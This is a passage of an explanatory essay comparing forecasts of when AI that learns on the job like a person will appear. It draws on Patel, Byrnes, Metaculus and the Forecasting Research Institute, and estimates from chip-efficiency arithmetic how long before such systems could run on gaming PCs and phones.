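He chose 2032 because seven years is a long time in AI. Seven years earlier, OpenAI had only just released GPT-1, the first model in the series behind ChatGPT. But he expected the chance of success each year to fall after 2030, because developers had been increasing the computing used to train the best models more than fourfold a year, and he thought they couldn't continue that beyond 2030. If nobody had succeeded by then, he thought the wait could be much longer.

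A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly, replied that he gave even odds that such a system would exist by the end of 2028. He expected AI to take over programming first and then speed up the rest of AI research, so that an advance otherwise due in 2032 would arrive the same year. In his scenario, developers first fine-tune models on new experience every week, then every day, until someone finds a better method.

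In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel said human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years, arriving between 2030 and 2035. He thought it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that had defeated people for decades. He also pointed out that AI companies were paying to train models in skills such as using Excel, which would be wasted effort if models could soon learn them on the job. This spending is some evidence of what companies expected in the next year or two, though teaching every copy a common skill once could be cheaper than having each copy learn it separately, even if each could.

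A reader answered that the automated researchers could cut 5 to 15 years of ordinary research to one to three without being brilliant learners, if they did the programming and helped to analyse experiments.

By November 2026, Patel had largely accepted this argument. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said this was most of a decade away. He now thought AI would match the best human researchers at AI research within a couple of years, and that this would greatly speed up progress. But eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still said that models lacked basic learning abilities, which made them less productive.

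The forecast depends heavily on how soon AI research is automated, which is still very uncertain. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, almost double the author's previous estimate.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel described a similar disagreement between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo put the chance that AI would outperform every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while Erdil put it at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

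Byrnes expects AGI to come from a different kind of AI than language models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guessed in 2025 that AGI was "probably 5–25 years" away, or 2030 to 2050, and added that nobody really knows. One of his tests for AGI is whether it could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year without help. He doesn't think language models will ever pass this test, so faster progress on them wouldn't necessarily bring his forecast forward.

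Scott Alexander's rule of thumb gives dates in the same range. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* puts even odds on an advance as important as the transformer within nine years (by 2035) and on one as important as deep learning within 16 years (by 2042). These dates are for any major new method, which may not solve learning.

### What people at AI companies have said

People inside AI companies have been more optimistic. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the field was three to five major papers away. Ali Behrouz, who led Google's work on Hope, said he doubted that his own method would be enough.

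By late 2026, Douglas's prediction looked too optimistic. Tests that year found that frontier models often failed to reuse what they had learned earlier in a series of tasks, and in November Patel still described the models' learning abilities as a weakness. Amodei and Karpathy gave no date that could be checked.

Some researchers think companies are improving the wrong methods. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes several who have left major AI companies to look for others. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build AI that learns continuously from its own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with methods they have already developed. But curing forgetting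 would not by itself let a machine learn from a few examples or work out an unfamiliar task.

### Which forecasts are about human-like learning

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters with strong track records, gives much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for the forecasters. Taking half of that 80% suggests the experts saw roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is less than even odds.

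Under the survey's demanding standard, AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasters on Metaculus expect easier standards to be met sooner. In July 2026, their median date for "weakly general AI" was August 2028. To meet that standard, a single system must pass a Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a language test, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The median date for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. That system must pass a two-hour conversation test, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a model car.

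| Forecast | What has to exist | Date | Requires human-like learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2025 | AI that learns any white-collar job as a person does | Even odds by 2032 | Yes |
| Reply by the *AI 2027* co-author | The same | Even odds by the end of 2028 | Yes |
| Patel, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* | Human-level continual learning | 2030–2035 | Yes |
| Byrnes, *Foom & Doom 1* | AI that can figure out new fields and run large projects alone | Probably 2030–2050 | Yes |
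| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Not necessarily |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Not necessarily |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than most professionals in every non-physical job | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Not necessarily |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system that passes four tests | Median August 2028 | Only for one video game |
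| Metaculus, first general AI system | One system that passes four harder tests | Median October 2032 | No |

A comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* explains how AI could outperform professionals in every job without learning as they do. An AI company could run tens of thousands of copies of a model, collect their experience, build practice exercises for whatever they did badly, and retrain them all. The model might need 1,000 times as much experience as a person, but the copies together could gather it faster than one person could.

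That system might meet the Forecasting Research Institute's criteria without helping someone who wants her own PC to learn from her, because the PC runs only one copy and has access to only one person's work. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* also points out that AI has improved quickly at programming partly because a thousand copies can attempt the same task at once, each with its own copy of the software. The PC can't learn from its owner's meetings this way, because nobody can replay a meeting with her manager a thousand times to see which answer works best.

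Rising test scores may therefore be weak evidence of when human-like learning will arrive. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that models have improved mainly because developers have given them more and better data, and that it isn't clear they learn much more from each example than they did a few years ago. Patel's 2025 forecast and those of his critic and Byrnes are more relevant to personal devices than the larger surveys, though each is only one person's judgment.

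### Three ways the delay could go

The table below uses three dates for the first human-like learner: 2028, from the reply to Patel; 2032, from Patel's original forecast; and 2050, the last year in Byrnes's range. It combines each date with three assumptions about what happens next.

Small models that run on gaming graphics cards have matched frontier models' test scores about a year later, and those that run on phones have done so up to two years later. These delays could stay about the same if human-like learning turns out to be a skill that developers can train into an ordinary language model, such as making good use of notes or very long inputs.

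A long input could need more memory than a PC has, though. People often say a new employee takes six months to become useful, and *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* asks why a model couldn't keep all six months in its input. Six months is about 1,000 working hours. At 2,000 words an hour, the podcast's figure for what a person hears and reads, that comes to 2 million words, or about 2.7 million tokens. If the model stored as much data per token as Llama 3 does, they would take up about 350 GB, the memory of 11 RTX 5090s. The PC would need a model that stored its input much more compactly.

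How quickly other companies could copy the ability is also uncertain. Developers train open models on a better model's answers, but *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out that those answers don't reveal how the better model was trained. If human-like learning depended on a secret method, the delay could grow. Patel had argued the opposite in December 2025, that anyone who used such a feature would soon see how it worked.

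**The first systems need large clusters and shrink slowly.** New methods often start out inefficient. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt warned in his reply to Patel's June 2025 essay that learning well from few examples might take a lot of computing per example. Alexander notes that companies already have huge data centres ready for any promising method, so they have little reason to make the first version small.

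Suppose the first system needs 1,000 gaming cards to run. By Epoch AI's estimate, leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Since a home PC can power only about one such card, better chips alone would take 20 years to close the gap:

1.4ⁿ = 1,000, so *n* ≈ 20 years

If better methods also cut the computing needed by a factor of three each year, the combined gain would be 4.2 times a year and the wait would fall to about five years. Three is the lowest of the earlier estimates of yearly progress for language models, but those estimates are for developing models rather than running them. Byrnes added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026 saying the sources of those gains wouldn't apply to brain-like AI. He meant that such AI wouldn't need years of improvement, but if it did start out large, his point would suggest it might shrink slowly.

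A phone can shed only about 4 watts of heat, compared with 575 watts for the gaming card, so it needs a further 144-fold improvement. That raises the total wait to about eight years with better methods, or 35 years without them.

**A new method starts on small hardware.** If Byrnes is right that one gaming card is enough, a gaming PC could run the first system as soon as someone released it. A phone would still have to wait for more efficient chips. By the earlier estimates, his system would use about 90 watts on existing chips, including 20 for reading 10 GB of knowledge ten times a second. That is about 22 times what a phone can use continuously. At 40% a year:

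1.4ⁿ = 22, so *n* ≈ 9 years

That means about 2036. With 100 GB of knowledge, Byrnes's corrected limit, the total is 270 watts and the date is about 2039. These waits start now rather than when the first system appears, so if human-like learning takes until 2050, phones may already be able to run it.

| Assumption | Device | Delay | First system in 2028 | In 2032 | In 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
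| Delay stays near a year | Gaming PC | 1 year | 2029 | 2033 | 2051 |
| | Phone | 2 years | 2030 | 2034 | 2052 |
| Large clusters that shrink slowly | Gaming PC | 5–20 years | 2033–2048 | 2037–2052 | 2055–2070 |
| | Phone | 8–35 years | 2036–2063 | 2040–2067 | 2058–2085 |
| New method on small hardware | Gaming PC | None | 2028 | 2032 | 2050 |
| | Phone | Until chips are efficient enough | 2036–2039 | 2036–2039 | 2050 |

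These dates show what follows from each assumption and are not confidence intervals. Even the 2028 dates require someone to release the system for people to run at home. Byrnes doesn't expect that to happen with the kind of AI he describes. He thinks that tens of thousands of groups would have enough hardware to train it, but that it could become superintelligent before its developers had finished testing it.

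### What would change the dates

If the delay stays near a year, the date of the first system matters far more than the device. Moving that date from 2028 to 2050 adds 22 years, while using a phone instead of a PC adds only one. The best evidence for such a short delay would be an open model that fits on a gaming card and, within about a year of the first successful frontier model, improves as much as that model did over a long series of tasks. A high score on an ordinary exam wouldn't count, because the model could have learned the answers before its release.

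If the first systems need large clusters, the forecasts depend most on how fast methods improve, which shifts the arrival date by 15 years for a gaming PC and 27 years for a phone. A need for large clusters would look more likely if a company sold an assistant that learned on the job but charged a great deal for each one because it needed many chips to itself. The prices of later versions would then give an early indication of how quickly the hardware requirements were falling.

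If a small system works from the start, a gaming PC could run it as soon as someone discovers the method. When a phone could run it also depends on how much memory the system reads and how fast chips become more energy-efficient. If the system had to read a separate byte for every operation, it would use about 20,000 watts, and with efficiency improving 40% a year, phones couldn't run it until about 2052. If efficiency improved only 20% a year, the nine-year wait for phones would become 17 years. The RTX 5090 does no more ordinary arithmetic per watt than the RTX 4090 did, so 40% a year is not guaranteed. Phones would also need more free memory to hold what a person knows, even by Byrnes's lower estimate.

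Video games might provide evidence that a small system can learn like a person. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, in 2027. If a program running on one graphics card beat a game released after its training, with about as much practice as a person needs and without losing its skill at earlier games, that would be strong evidence. Success by a large model that had practised on thousands of similar games would be much weaker evidence.

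Byrnes expects brain-like AI to look unimpressive until at most two years before it surpasses people, so there may be little warning. A lack of impressive results from small systems in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against him, though we would also expect it if he were wrong.
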